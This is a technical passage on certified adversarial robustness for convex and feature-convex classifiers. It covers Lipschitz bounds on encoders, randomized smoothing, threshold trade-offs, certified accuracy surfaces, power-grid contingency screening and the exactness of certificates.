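where L is the largest ratio between the change in the features, measured in the feature norm, and the change in the input, measured in the input norm. The dual norm is that of the feature norm. Every feature norm gives a valid radius, so one can compute several and keep the largest.

The feature norm that gives the largest radius depends on the gradient. Suppose there are d inputs, the input distance is ℓ1, and φ(x) = (x, |x|). Then L is 2, √2 or 1 for features measured in ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. If the gradient has only one nonzero entry, its dual norm is the same in all three cases, so ℓ∞ gives twice the radius of ℓ1. If all 2d entries have the same absolute value c, the denominator (L times the dual norm) is 2c with ℓ1 and 2dc with ℓ∞, so ℓ1 gives a radius d times larger.

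For this particular map there is also a formula that avoids the choice. Split the gradient into the part u that belongs to x and the part v that belongs to |x|. When xᵢ changes, the tangent plane's value changes at rate uᵢ + vᵢ or uᵢ − vᵢ, depending on the sign of xᵢ, so never faster than |uᵢ| + |vᵢ|. Hence

r(x) = m(x) / ‖ |u| + |v| ‖\*

is a valid radius, with the dual of the input norm. It is never smaller than the radius from the theorem with the same norm on inputs and features. At the centre of the ring example, where u = (0, 0) and v = (−1, −1), the theorem gives 0.5 in all three norms. The new formula gives 1 in ℓ1, 0.707 in ℓ2 and 0.5 in ℓ∞, which are the exact radii.

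The input distance doesn't have to be a norm. Brau and colleagues describe a Lipschitz certificate for text whose radius is a number of edits. A feature-convex classifier can also certify a number of edits if its features are word counts. Inserting or deleting a word changes the list of counts by 1 in ℓ1, and replacing a word changes it by 2, so the map from messages to counts has Lipschitz constant 2. With a margin of 10 and a largest slope of 2, the radius is 10/(2 · 2) = 2.5, so two or fewer edits cannot change the answer.

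### Deep encoders

Absolute values are a simple choice of feature map, and Pfrommer and colleagues suggest more sophisticated ones as future work. An obvious candidate is an encoder, a deep network trained to turn images, sound or text into informative features. With an encoder, the classifier can represent far more decision regions. Any ordinary network with one output and a linear last layer is already a feature-convex classifier if its earlier layers are Lipschitz, with those layers as φ and the last layer as g. But because g is then linear, convexity contributes nothing to the certificate, and the radius depends entirely on how well one can bound Lip(φ).

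A robust decision in feature space does not by itself make the classifier robust to changes in the input. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) explains that an encoder may improve accuracy and still map two nearly identical inputs to distant features. A perturbation too small to notice could then move the features outside any radius that the score guarantees around φ(x).

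The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on Lip(φ), but it grows quickly with depth. Fifty layers with a constant of 2 each give 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Attention layers, the central component of transformers, have no global Lipschitz constant. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that all existing upper bounds on their Lipschitz constants assume inputs of limited size.

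Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) show how large the provable constants can get in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They trained language models with 145 million parameters while limiting the size of the weights. A model with a Lipschitz bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. At that bound, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of 10⁻²⁶³.

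Such a bound is probably very loose. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, so Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the worst case. The bound also allows for changes in the encoder's output that no permitted input can produce. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) makes this point about Lipschitz certificates, which guard against every output change up to a given size.

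Some of the sensitivity is real, though. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 reduces that margin to zero, so no valid certified radius for that network on that image can exceed about 0.07. A network built from layers with Lipschitz constant 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

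One response is therefore to control the encoder's constant during training, as *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* does. This gives a full guarantee in input distance, but limiting the weights can reduce accuracy. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) instead uses a local constant, which holds only near x, to convert a radius in feature space to one in input space. The certified radius must then stay within the neighbourhood where the constant is valid.

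In either case the constant must be a true upper bound. The power method, a common algorithm for estimating a layer's constant, approaches it from below, so stopping early gives too small a constant and too large a radius. Brau and colleagues cite a test by Tobler and colleagues, who exploited flaws in a published certifier. The certifier reported 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust at ℓ2 radius 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance.

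### Guarantees that stop at the features

If no useful bound on the encoder exists, one can leave out the Lipschitz inequality and report the radius in feature space, m(x)/‖s‖\*. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (Feng, Tan and Pilanci, 2026) does this. Its system averages the encoder features of a speech recognition model, such as OpenAI's Whisper, over a recording and passes the result to a small network that identifies the language. "Convex" in the title refers to the training problem. The scores need not be convex, so the certificate uses a global Lipschitz bound instead of a tangent plane.

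They compute a number B from the small network's weights such that no language's score can change by more than B per unit of ℓ2 distance in feature space. If the top language leads the runner-up by M, the certified feature radius is

r_h = M / (2B).

The factor of 2 is needed because the top score can fall while the runner-up's score rises. If the encoder has a Lipschitz constant L_E, the radius in the audio is r_h/L_E. This audio radius can be very pessimistic for deep transformers, so Feng and colleagues treat the feature radius as their main result and the audio radius only as a conservative diagnostic.

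No change to the averaged features shorter than the feature radius r_h alters the detected language. This guarantee is useful if the features themselves are disturbed, for example by rounding when a system stores them with fewer digits. It does not protect against someone who alters the recording, because an inaudible change might move the features by more than r_h. Checking whether the features of a particular altered recording stay within the radius is no easier than running the classifier on it. A certificate is valuable because it covers inputs that nobody has tried, and for changes to the recording that requires a bound on how far the encoder can move the features.

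### Smoothing the encoder with noise

Randomized smoothing can supply such a bound for any encoder. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) uses it because it is hard to analyse directly how input changes affect a complex encoder's features. The smoothed encoder averages the original encoder's features over many copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise added.

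The averaging limits how fast the features can change. Let F be an encoder whose feature vectors have ℓ2 length 1, and let ε be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each entry. The smoothed encoder is φ(x) = E[F(x + ε)], where E denotes the average over the noise. Take a direction u in input space and a direction v in feature space, both of length 1. As x moves along u, v·φ(x) changes at the rate

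E[(v·F(x + ε)) (u·ε)] / σ².

Since v·F is always between −1 and 1, this rate is at most E|u·ε|/σ², which equals √(2/π)/σ. The smoothed encoder therefore has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 0.80/σ, however deep the original network is and whatever its layers are. With a convex score on top, the certificate becomes

r(x) = σ m(x) / (0.80 ‖s‖₂).

For σ = 0.5 and a feature radius m(x)/‖s‖₂ of 0.3, the input radius is 0.19.

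A program can only estimate the average from a finite number of noisy copies. Suppose each estimate, for the original input and the altered one, is within e of its true average. The estimated features can then move by up to 2e more than the Lipschitz bound allows, so the feature radius has to shrink by 2e before it is converted to an input radius. With 10,000 copies, a standard concentration inequality gives e = 0.05 with a failure probability below 0.04% per estimate. The radius in the example falls from 0.19 to 0.125, and the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

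Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, derive a different guarantee, for the angle between feature vectors. They measure it by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Let c be the average cosine similarity between the features of x and those of its noisy copies, and let N(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If an attacker changes x by at most ρ in ℓ2 distance, the smoothed features of the altered input have a cosine similarity with the original features of x of at least

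2N(N⁻¹((1 + c)/2) − ρ/σ) − 1,

provided that this number is positive. For example, with c = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.25, the similarity stays above 0.74.

The guarantee is strong only if noise barely affects the original encoder. With σ = 0.5, Xia and colleagues could certify a similarity of at least 0.5 only up to an average radius of 0.10 for CLIP, an image encoder trained on pictures and their captions. Without changing CLIP, they added a small network that removes noise before the encoder and another that corrects the features after it, which raised the average radius to 0.455. For a similar encoder, SigLIP 2, the radius rose from 0.13 to 0.51.

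If the final decision depends only on cosine similarities, the guarantee extends to it. On images from 50 ImageNet classes, Xia and colleagues certified 81.3% of SigLIP 2's answers as correct at radius 0.5 and 64.0% at radius 1. Smoothing only the encoder lost little certified accuracy compared with smoothing the whole classifier in the usual way, which gave 80.9% and 67.6%.

Matching photographs to captions was harder, because many captions are close to each other in feature space. Without noise, SigLIP 2 ranked the right caption first for 67.7% of photographs, but with σ = 0.25 the certified share at radius 0.125 was only 27.3%. More noise lowers the Lipschitz constant but also blurs the features. The certified share at radius zero fell from 65.4% at σ = 0.125 to 60.1% at σ = 0.25 and 43.9% at σ = 0.5.

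The certificate covers only ℓ2 changes and decisions based on cosine similarity. Xia and colleagues also smoothed the image encoders of models that generate text about images, but they measured resistance to attacks without certifying the output. Under one strong attack, smoothing raised the share of correct captions from LLaVA from 1% to 65%. The attack could change every pixel value by up to 16/255. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that allows an ℓ2 distance of up to about 24, far beyond the radii they certified for features or classifications.

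## What the decision threshold does

A designer can adjust τ after training without changing the score or the feature map. This moves the decision boundary, which changes every certified radius.

### How the radius grows with τ

Adding a constant to a function does not change its slope, so τ enters the certificate only through the margin:

r(x) = (g(φ(x)) + τ) / (Lip(φ) · ‖s‖\*).

As long as the margin is positive, raising τ by 1 adds 1/(Lip(φ)·‖s‖\*) to the radius. Solving for τ gives the shift needed for a desired radius r:

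τ = r · Lip(φ) · ‖s‖\* − g(φ(x)).

Take three sensitive inputs A, B and C, with Lip(φ) = 1.

| Input | Score | ‖s‖\* | Radius at τ = 0 | Radius at τ = 1 | τ needed for radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.2 | 1 | none | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A has the highest score, but its certified radius grows the least because the score is steepest at A. At τ = 0 the classifier puts C in class 2, so C has no certificate. At τ = 1 it detects C and certifies a larger radius for it than for A. A global Lipschitz bound L would add the same 1/L to every radius, so the order of the inputs by radius would never change.

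The last column helps a designer choose τ. To certify a given share of a sample at radius 1, the designer computes the τ each input requires and picks a value large enough for that share. Here τ = 1.2 certifies B and C, and τ = 2 certifies all three. The exact radii also grow with τ, though usually at a different rate.

### The price of a higher τ

A higher τ also moves harmless inputs into class 1. Suppose the test set contains three harmless inputs, with scores −3, −0.5 and 0.1. At τ = 0, the classifier correctly puts the first two in class 2. At τ = 1, only the input with score −3 remains in class 2, and above τ = 3, all three are in class 1.

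Pfrommer and colleagues note that as τ grows, the classifier approaches one that assigns every input to class 1, with infinite certified radii and zero accuracy on class 2. A large radius therefore means little without the classifier's error rate on harmless inputs at the same threshold.

Mail administrators often move the threshold the other way, for example by raising SpamAssassin's cut-off from 5 to 8, which lowers τ from −5 to −8. Fewer legitimate messages land in the spam folder, but the margin of every spam message falls by 3. If the largest test weight is 3, the certified radius of each message still marked as spam falls by one test result.

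Moving the threshold in favour of one class sometimes reduces the other class's certified radius instead of its accuracy. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) found this for malware detection with *RS-Del*, a form of randomized smoothing for files. *RS-Del* makes many copies of a program file, deletes random bytes from each, runs a detector on the copies and counts how many are classified as malware. The certified radius is the number of byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that are guaranteed not to change the result. With 99.5% of bytes deleted and the usual 50% cut-off, the median certified radius was 137 bytes. Lowering the share of copies needed to call a file malware raised the median for malware to as much as 582 bytes, at the same accuracy.

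Their formula explains why accuracy did not suffer. If a share μ of the votes goes to the predicted class and that class needs a share ν to win, the radius is

log(1 + ν − μ) / log(0.995), rounded down.

With ν = 0.5, a radius of 137 requires μ to be at least 99.7%. The detector's votes were therefore almost unanimous on at least half the files, and moving the cut-off changes few of those decisions. A radius of 582 corresponds to a cut-off of about 5%. At that cut-off, harmless files need about 95% of the votes, which limits their certified radius to about 10 bytes. Huang and colleagues accept this limit because attackers have little reason to make a harmless file look malicious.

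### The certified accuracy surface

Pfrommer and colleagues describe the whole trade-off with a function of two variables. Γ(r, τ) is the share of class 1 test inputs that the classifier with shift τ puts in class 1 with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 it is the ordinary accuracy on class 1, which they call α₁(τ). The accuracy on class 2 is α₂(τ). For the six inputs above, the values are:

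| τ | α₂(τ) | Γ(0, τ) | Γ(0.5, τ) | Γ(1, τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Raising τ from 0 to 1 loses one harmless input and certifies no additional sensitive inputs at radius 1. Raising it to 2 loses no more harmless inputs and certifies all three sensitive inputs at that radius.

The surface extends the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of positives a classifier detects against the share of negatives it wrongly flags as the threshold varies. Plotting Γ(0, τ) against 1 − α₂(τ) gives this curve. Each r > 0 gives a curve that never rises above the ROC curve and shows how many detections survive any attack shorter than r. Pfrommer and colleagues plot their surface against r and the difference α₁(τ) − α₂(τ), which is easier to interpret than τ.

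Drawing the surface takes only two stored numbers per class 1 input: its score gᵢ and its denominator kᵢ = Lip(φ)·‖sᵢ‖\*. Input i counts towards Γ(r, τ) if its margin is positive and

τ ≥ r kᵢ − gᵢ.

For a fixed input, the right-hand side is a line in r with slope kᵢ and intercept −gᵢ. For r > 0, Γ(r, τ) is the share of these lines that pass through or below the point (r, τ). One forward and one backward pass per input are therefore enough for every threshold and radius. Class 2 inputs require only their scores, and each additional norm requires one more denominator per class 1 input.

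Pfrommer and colleagues call the same computation prohibitive for conventional certification methods. For randomized smoothing, whether this is true depends on where the threshold is applied. If the threshold is part of the classifier that votes, changing it can change every vote, so the sampling has to be repeated. Huang and colleagues instead apply the threshold to the share of votes, so the estimated share is enough to compute the radius at any threshold.

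An ROC curve depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. As *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) points out, no monotonic transformation of the scores affects it. The surface has no such immunity, because the certificate also uses the slope. Replacing g by e^g, for example, keeps the score convex and the ranking unchanged. With the cut-off moved to match, the decisions stay the same too, but the radius becomes

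(1 − e^(−m(x))) / (Lip(φ) · ‖s‖\*),

where m and s are the original margin and subgradient. This is always smaller than before. At τ = 0, B's radius falls from 2 to 1.26. Two classifiers with identical ROC curves can therefore have different surfaces.

### The balanced threshold

For their comparisons, Pfrommer and colleagues set τ so that the two classes have equal accuracy, then plot Γ against r. In the six-input example, τ = 0 gives an accuracy of 2/3 on each class. Exact equality may be impossible on a finite test set, so they choose the threshold with the smallest difference in accuracy between the classes.

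Without a rule of this kind, a method could get longer radii just by raising τ and accepting more false alarms. The balanced threshold prevents this and lets one accuracy figure describe both classes. Methods can still differ in accuracy, so a comparison has to consider both radii and accuracy.

In biometrics, the error rate at this threshold is called the equal error rate. If both classes have error rate e, the overall error rate is also e, whatever the class proportions. The best threshold for any given proportions does at least as well. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), a guide to software for evaluating such systems, therefore treats the equal error rate as the most pessimistic operating point. It also warns that a system can improve its equal error rate while its errors increase at thresholds far from the balanced one.

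Those distant thresholds matter when the sensitive class is rare. Suppose a malware scanner is 95% accurate on both classes and checks a million files, of which 1,000 are malware. It catches 950 of them but raises 49,950 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. If the operator can handle only about 5,000 false alarms, the false positive rate has to fall from 5% to 0.5%. This requires lowering τ, which shortens every certified radius and removes some detections. The curve at the balanced threshold does not show how much certified accuracy would remain at the lower one.

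*Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) argues that the measure used to evaluate a classifier must fit the way its threshold is chosen. If the costs of errors are known, one suitable measure is the expected cost, which *t-EER* (2023) describes for biometric systems. It extends naturally to certified accuracy. Let π be the proportion of sensitive inputs, c₁ the cost of a miss and c₂ the cost of a false alarm. The cost per input is at most

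c₁ π (1 − Γ(r, τ)) + c₂ (1 − π)(1 − α₂(τ))

when an attacker can change sensitive inputs by less than r. The formula counts every sensitive input without a certificate at r as a miss.

Suppose a miss counts twice as much as a false alarm in the six-input example. With no attacker, the best τ lies between 0.2 and 0.5, where the classifier detects all three sensitive inputs and wrongly flags one harmless input. With an attacker at r = 1, the best τ lies between 2 and 3. The error weights and proportions are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the attacker.

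### Setting the threshold on test data

Pfrommer and colleagues used the test data to balance the two accuracies. They took the threshold for their own classifiers from the ROC curve. For randomized smoothing, they ran a binary search on the test set until the accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. They could instead have used the fifth of the training data that they had set aside for validation.

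A deployed classifier has no labels for its future inputs, so its threshold τ has to come from other data. The reported accuracies are therefore slightly idealized. The effect on overall accuracy is probably small, because the procedure fits only τ to as many as 1,000 test inputs. The equality between the classes is more idealized, because with about 500 inputs per class and a true accuracy of 95%, chance alone moves each class's measured accuracy by about one point. The individual certificates are unaffected, since they hold for any τ, but the share of inputs that have one depends on τ.

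*Eye Know You Too* (2022), a study of identifying people by their eye movements, compared thresholds fitted to the test set with thresholds taken from validation data. With the test-set thresholds, its four models had equal error rates between 5.2% and 8.6%. With the validation thresholds, they rejected the right person in 8.6% to 15.5% of cases and accepted the wrong one in 0.7% to 2.8%. The average of the two error rates across all four models was still about 6.6%, so the test-set figure was a good guide to average performance but a poor guide to the rate of either kind of error.

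### Screening power grids without missing a failure

A threshold fitted to data cannot guarantee that a detector catches all malware, because no formula defines malware. In *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks*, Christianson, Cui and colleagues (2024) studied a problem that does have such a formula, and used it to build convex classifiers with a proven false negative rate of zero.

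The problem comes from electricity grids. An operator plans how much power enters or leaves the grid at each point. If a line fails, its power shifts to other lines and may overload them, which can start a chain of failures. The operator wants to know whether a plan keeps every line within its limit after any combination of up to k failures. The number of combinations grows roughly as the number of lines to the power k, so checking them all soon becomes impractical.

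In the standard linear model of power flow, a plan x is safe if it satisfies a list of inequalities aⱼ·x ≤ bⱼ, one for each line limit after each combination of failures. The safe plans therefore form a convex region, which suits an ICNN with safe plans as class 2 and dangerous ones as class 1. There are no false negatives (dangerous plans classified as safe) if the network's safe region lies inside the true one.

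Christianson and colleagues check this one inequality at a time. Let g(x) ≤ 0 define the network's safe region, and let zⱼ be the largest value of aⱼ·x in that region. Finding zⱼ is a convex optimization problem because the region is convex. The network has no false negatives exactly when zⱼ ≤ bⱼ for every j.

If the check fails, they rescale the input. Let ρ be the largest of the ratios zⱼ/bⱼ, and replace g(x) by g(ρx). Suppose the new classifier calls x safe. Then ρx lies in the old safe region, so

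aⱼ·(ρx) ≤ zⱼ ≤ ρbⱼ,

and dividing by ρ gives aⱼ·x ≤ bⱼ for every j. The plan is therefore truly safe. The method requires the network's safe region to be bounded and the plan x = 0 to satisfy every inequality with room to spare.

Raising τ shrinks the network's safe region towards the inputs with the lowest score, whereas rescaling shrinks it towards zero, which is known to be safe. If the lowest-scoring inputs are dangerous, raising τ avoids misses only when the network classifies every plan as dangerous.

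The adjustment works on a network that has already been trained, but it can produce many false alarms. In n dimensions, shrinking a region by a factor ρ divides its volume by ρⁿ. In the 26-dimensional test problem used by Christianson and colleagues, a factor of only 1.1 removes 92% of the volume. In their experiments, they therefore included the rescaling in training. After 500 ordinary passes through the training data, they ran another 9,500, recomputing ρ and measuring the error of the rescaled network. This let the network learn a shape that loses less when it shrinks.

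They tested the method on the IEEE 39-bus network, a standard model grid, with up to two lines failing at once. They left out failures that split the grid or that were infeasible more than 90% of the time, since operators should handle those separately. After they removed redundant constraints, 3,613 inequalities remained. The results for 2,000 test plans were:

| Method | Dangerous plans missed | Safe plans flagged |
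|---|---|---|
| Rescaled ICNNs | 0 | 2–5% |
| Ordinary neural networks | 1–3% | 0.5–1% |

A theorem guarantees that the ICNNs miss none of the possible dangerous plans, within the linear model and for the listed failures. Ordinary networks still missed some, even when dangerous plans were given more weight in training. The ICNNs were also 10 to 20 times faster than checking all the inequalities, although training them requires solving thousands of optimization problems.

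Christianson and colleagues also used the ICNNs to choose plans, replacing the long list of inequalities with the single condition g(ρx) ≤ 0. Using an ICNN with one hidden layer made finding the cheapest safe plan almost ten times faster and raised the plan's cost by at most 0.1% on average. Because the safe region was smaller, about 1% more of the test cases had no acceptable plan.

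## When the certified radius equals the true distance

For max(x, 5x − 20) at x = 2, the certified radius equals the exact radius. For x² − 1 at x = 3, the certified radius is 1.33 and the exact radius is 2. The same formula gives both certified radii, and the gap between the certified and exact radius depends on the shape of the score, the feature map and the norm.

### Two meanings of "tight"

The feature-convex certificate is always the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the numbers in its formula alone, but it equals the exact radius only at some inputs.

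The formula uses the margin m, the slope k = ‖s‖\* and the Lipschitz constant L of the feature map. For any positive values of m, k and L, some classifier has an exact radius of m/(Lk). To construct it, let φ(x) = Lx, let g(z) = w·z with ‖w‖\* = k, and choose τ so that the margin at x is m. The margin is then linear in the input, with weight vector Lw, whose dual norm is Lk, so the exact radius is m/(Lk). Any formula that gave a larger radius from the same m, k and L would be wrong for this classifier.

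At x = 3, for example, the scores x² − 1 and 6x − 10 both have margin 8 and slope 6. The linear score reaches zero at a distance of 1.33 and the quadratic score at a distance of 2. The formula gives 1.33 for both. A larger radius would be wrong for the linear score, so improving on the formula requires more information about the classifier than its margin and slope.

### The condition for exactness

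With Δ = φ(x + δ) − φ(x) for the change in the features, the three inequalities in the certificate's proof form the chain

m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) + s·Δ ≥ m(x) − ‖s‖\*‖Δ‖ ≥ m(x) − Lip(φ)‖s‖\*‖δ‖.

The certificate is exact at x if and only if a single perturbation of length r(x) turns all three inequalities into equalities.

Suppose such a perturbation δ exists. The last expression is zero when ‖δ‖ = r(x), so m(x + δ) is also zero and x + δ is in class 2. Hence R(x) ≤ r(x). A valid certificate never exceeds the exact radius, so r(x) = R(x).

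Conversely, suppose r(x) = R(x). The margin is continuous, so the class 2 inputs form a closed set, and one of them, x + δ₀, is nearest to x, at distance ‖δ₀‖ = R(x) = r(x). The chain therefore starts with a number at most zero and ends with zero. Every expression in it must then be zero, so all three inequalities are equalities.

Each equality has a geometric meaning:

- **Tangent plane:** the score stays on its tangent plane all the way from φ(x) to φ(x + δ). The gap between a convex function and its tangent plane is itself convex and never negative, so if it is zero at both ends of a segment, it is zero in between.
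- **Hölder:** the features move in a direction in which the tangent plane falls as fast as possible.
- **Lipschitz:** the feature map stretches δ by its full Lipschitz constant. The identity map always does.

The same chain shows how much each inequality costs. Let δ₀ lead to the nearest class 2 input, where the margin is zero, and let Δ₀ be the resulting change in the features. Then

R(x) − r(x) = (D + H + E) / (Lip(φ)‖s‖\*),

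where

D = −m(x) − s·Δ₀ is the loss from curvature,

H = ‖s‖\*‖Δ₀‖ + s·Δ₀ is the loss from direction,

E = ‖s‖\*(Lip(φ)‖δ₀‖ − ‖Δ₀‖) is the loss from the feature map.

These terms are all nonnegative. The certificate for 1 − |x| is exact only with the ℓ∞ norm on the features, and the whole shortfall in the other two norms is loss from direction.

For a ReLU score of the raw input, if x lies inside a linear piece of the score, the condition on the tangent plane is that a nearest point on the zero set of that piece's linear function also belongs to the piece. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) makes a similar distinction for networks that need not be convex. If the nearest adversarial example lies in the same piece as x, the piece's linear function describes the boundary there. If not, the certificate relies on the distance from x to the edge of the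 piece.

A convex score doesn't need this restriction. For max(x, 5x − 20) at x = 6, the steep piece ends at x = 5, a distance of 1. The margin is 10 and the slope is 5, so the tangent-plane certificate is 2, which extends past the end of that piece. The certificate is valid but not exact, since the margin doesn't reach zero until x = 0, a distance of 6.

### Loss from curvature

For x² − 1 at x = 3, the nearest boundary point is x = 1. The tangent line at x = 3 has the value 8 − 6·2 = −4 at x = 1, where the true margin is zero, so the loss from curvature is D = 4. Dividing D by the slope gives 4/6 ≈ 0.67, the difference between the true distance of 2 and the certified radius of 1.33.

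The score |x| − 1 has the same boundary and makes the same decision on every input. At x = 3 its margin is 2 and its slope is 1, so the certified radius is 2, which equals the true distance to the boundary. That distance is the same for both classifiers, but only this score gives a certified radius equal to it, so tightness depends on the score rather than on the decisions.

The gap between the certified and exact radii can grow without limit. For |x|^p − 1 with p ≥ 1, the ratio of the certified to the exact radius approaches 1/p as x grows. For e^x − 1, the exact radius at a positive x is x, but the certified radius is 1 − e^(−x), which is always less than 1.

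Straightening the score reduces this loss. Let h be an increasing, concave and smooth function with h(0) = 0, and suppose that h(m(x)) is still convex in x. Replacing the margin m by h(m) leaves the decisions unchanged, and the certified radius for an identity map becomes

h(m) / (h′(m)‖s‖\*).

Because h is concave, h(m) ≥ m h′(m), so the new radius is at least m/‖s‖\*. For example, h(m) = √(m + 1) − 1 turns the margin x² − 1 into |x| − 1. However, the transformed score must stay convex, which is restrictive. A ReLU score is piecewise linear, and bending a sloping piece downwards makes that piece concave, so the transformed score is no longer convex.

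### One score, three norms

A score can be exact in one norm but not in another. For example, the score ‖x‖₂ − 1 has the unit disc as its class 2 region. At (3, 4), the margin is 4 and the gradient is (0.6, 0.8).

| Distance | Certified radius | Exact radius | Nearest class 2 input | Loss from curvature | Loss from direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4/0.8 = 5 | 5.59 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.01 | 0.57 |
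| ℓ2 | 4/1 = 4 | 4 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0 |
| ℓ∞ | 4/1.4 ≈ 2.86 | 3 | (0, 1) | 0.14 | 0 |

The last two columns are in units of distance. In ℓ2, the shortest route to the disc follows the gradient, and the score is linear along it. In ℓ1, the certificate allows for an attack that changes only the second entry, which has the larger slope. Changing that entry by 5 would reach (3, −1), which is still outside the disc. The best attack changes both entries. In ℓ∞, the best attack lowers both entries by 3. The tangent plane gives the same direction, but the score curves upwards along it.

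No score that is smooth at (3, 4) can give an exact certificate there in all three norms. An exact certificate requires the zero line of the score's tangent plane at (3, 4) to touch the disc at the nearest class 2 input. The table lists a different nearest input for each norm, so exactness in all three would require three different lines, but a smooth score has only one tangent plane at the point. A designer who wants exact certificates therefore has to choose the norm before choosing the score.

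### Distance as a score

Once the norm is fixed, every convex class 2 region has a convex score with exact certificates. Let C be a nonempty closed convex set and define

d(x) = the smallest ‖x − y‖ over all y in C.

With τ = 0, the classifier assigns exactly the inputs in C to class 2.

To see that d is convex, take inputs x and x′ with nearest points y and y′ in C, and a weight θ between 0 and 1. The weighted average θy + (1 − θ)y′ is also in C, so

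d(θx + (1 − θ)x′) ≤ ‖θ(x − y) + (1 − θ)(x′ − y′)‖ ≤ θd(x) + (1 − θ)d(x′).

Pfrommer and colleagues give this proof for ℓ2 distance to show that any closed convex set can be the class 2 region of a convex classifier. The proof uses only the triangle inequality, so it works for any norm.

Moving x by some distance changes d by at most that distance, so d has Lipschitz constant at most 1, and every subgradient s has dual norm at most 1. The certified radius d(x)/‖s‖\* is therefore at least d(x). Since d(x) is the exact radius, which no valid certificate exceeds, the certified radius equals d(x).

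Near (3, 4), the ℓ1 distance to the unit disc is d(x) = x₁ + x₂ − √2. Its gradient is (1, 1), which has ℓ∞ norm 1, so the certified radius at (3, 4) equals the true distance, 5.59. The same score gives certified radii of 3.95 in ℓ2 and 2.79 in ℓ∞, both less than the exact radii.

The signed distance extends d inside C, where it equals minus the distance to the boundary. Each plane that touches C without cutting through it gives a linear function whose weight vector has dual norm 1. The signed distance at any point is the largest value of these functions at that point, so it is still convex and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Its absolute value is therefore also an exact certificate for class 2.

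Signed distances are also useful for classifiers whose regions are not convex. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves that the signed distance of any binary classifier on a bounded, connected domain has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1, although the proof connects inputs of different classes by a straight segment inside the domain, which a connected domain need not contain. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau and colleagues describe the distance to the boundary as the largest possible certificate and call models designed to output it signed distance classifiers. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out that one gradient step is a guaranteed attack on such a model. The perturbation −f(x)∇f(x), where f(x) is the signed distance, leads straight to the boundary. An attacker can use the score to find the shortest successful attack, but the score does not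 make that attack shorter.

The signed distance is hard to obtain in practice. Béthune and colleagues show that it gives the largest certificates among classifiers of maximum accuracy, but this ideal classifier depends on the unknown data distribution. They were still able to train a network with Lipschitz constant 1 to reproduce the signed distance to a snowflake curve with an almost fractal boundary. In *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) built networks whose gradient always has length 1 and found that these networks approximate a signed distance classifier. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) learns signed distances to detect unusual inputs. Since an attack of length ε can change such a score by at most ε, the paper bounds the area under the ROC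 curve for every attack size.

The certified radius can be smaller than the true distance even when the score has slope 1 almost everywhere. For example, the score max(x₁, x₂) has a gradient of length 1 except where x₁ = x₂, and its class 2 region is the quadrant where neither entry is positive. At (1.01, 1) the certified ℓ2 radius is 1.01, but the nearest class 2 input is the origin, 1.42 away. The gap arises because the level sets of the true distance are rounded near the quadrant's corner, while those of the score have sharp corners on the line x₁ = x₂.

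### How the threshold changes tightness

The threshold shift τ changes how much of the exact radius the certificate captures. Let the feature map be the identity and fix an input x. As τ varies, the exact radius becomes a function of the margin:

R(m) = the smallest ‖δ‖ with g(x + δ) ≤ g(x) − m.

This function is convex. If δ₁ lowers the score by at least m₁ and δ₂ lowers it by at least m₂, their midpoint lowers it by at least (m₁ + m₂)/2, because g is convex. The midpoint's length is at most the average of their lengths. The same holds for other weighted averages.

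The certified radius m/‖s‖\* is the tangent to the true distance R(m) at m = 0. If g is smooth at x, a short step of length t in the direction of steepest descent lowers the score by almost t‖s‖\*, so R(m) is close to m/‖s‖\* for small margins. At a kink, this holds when s is the subgradient with the smallest dual norm.

Since R(m) is convex and starts at zero, R(m)/m never decreases as m grows. The share of the exact radius that the certificate captures, r/R, therefore never increases. For the score x² at x = 3, the numbers are:

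| τ | Margin | Certified radius | Exact radius | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.172 | 97% |
| −5 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 87% |
| −1 | 8 | 1.33 | 2 | 67% |
| 0 | 9 | 1.5 | 3 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 1.67 | infinite | 0% |

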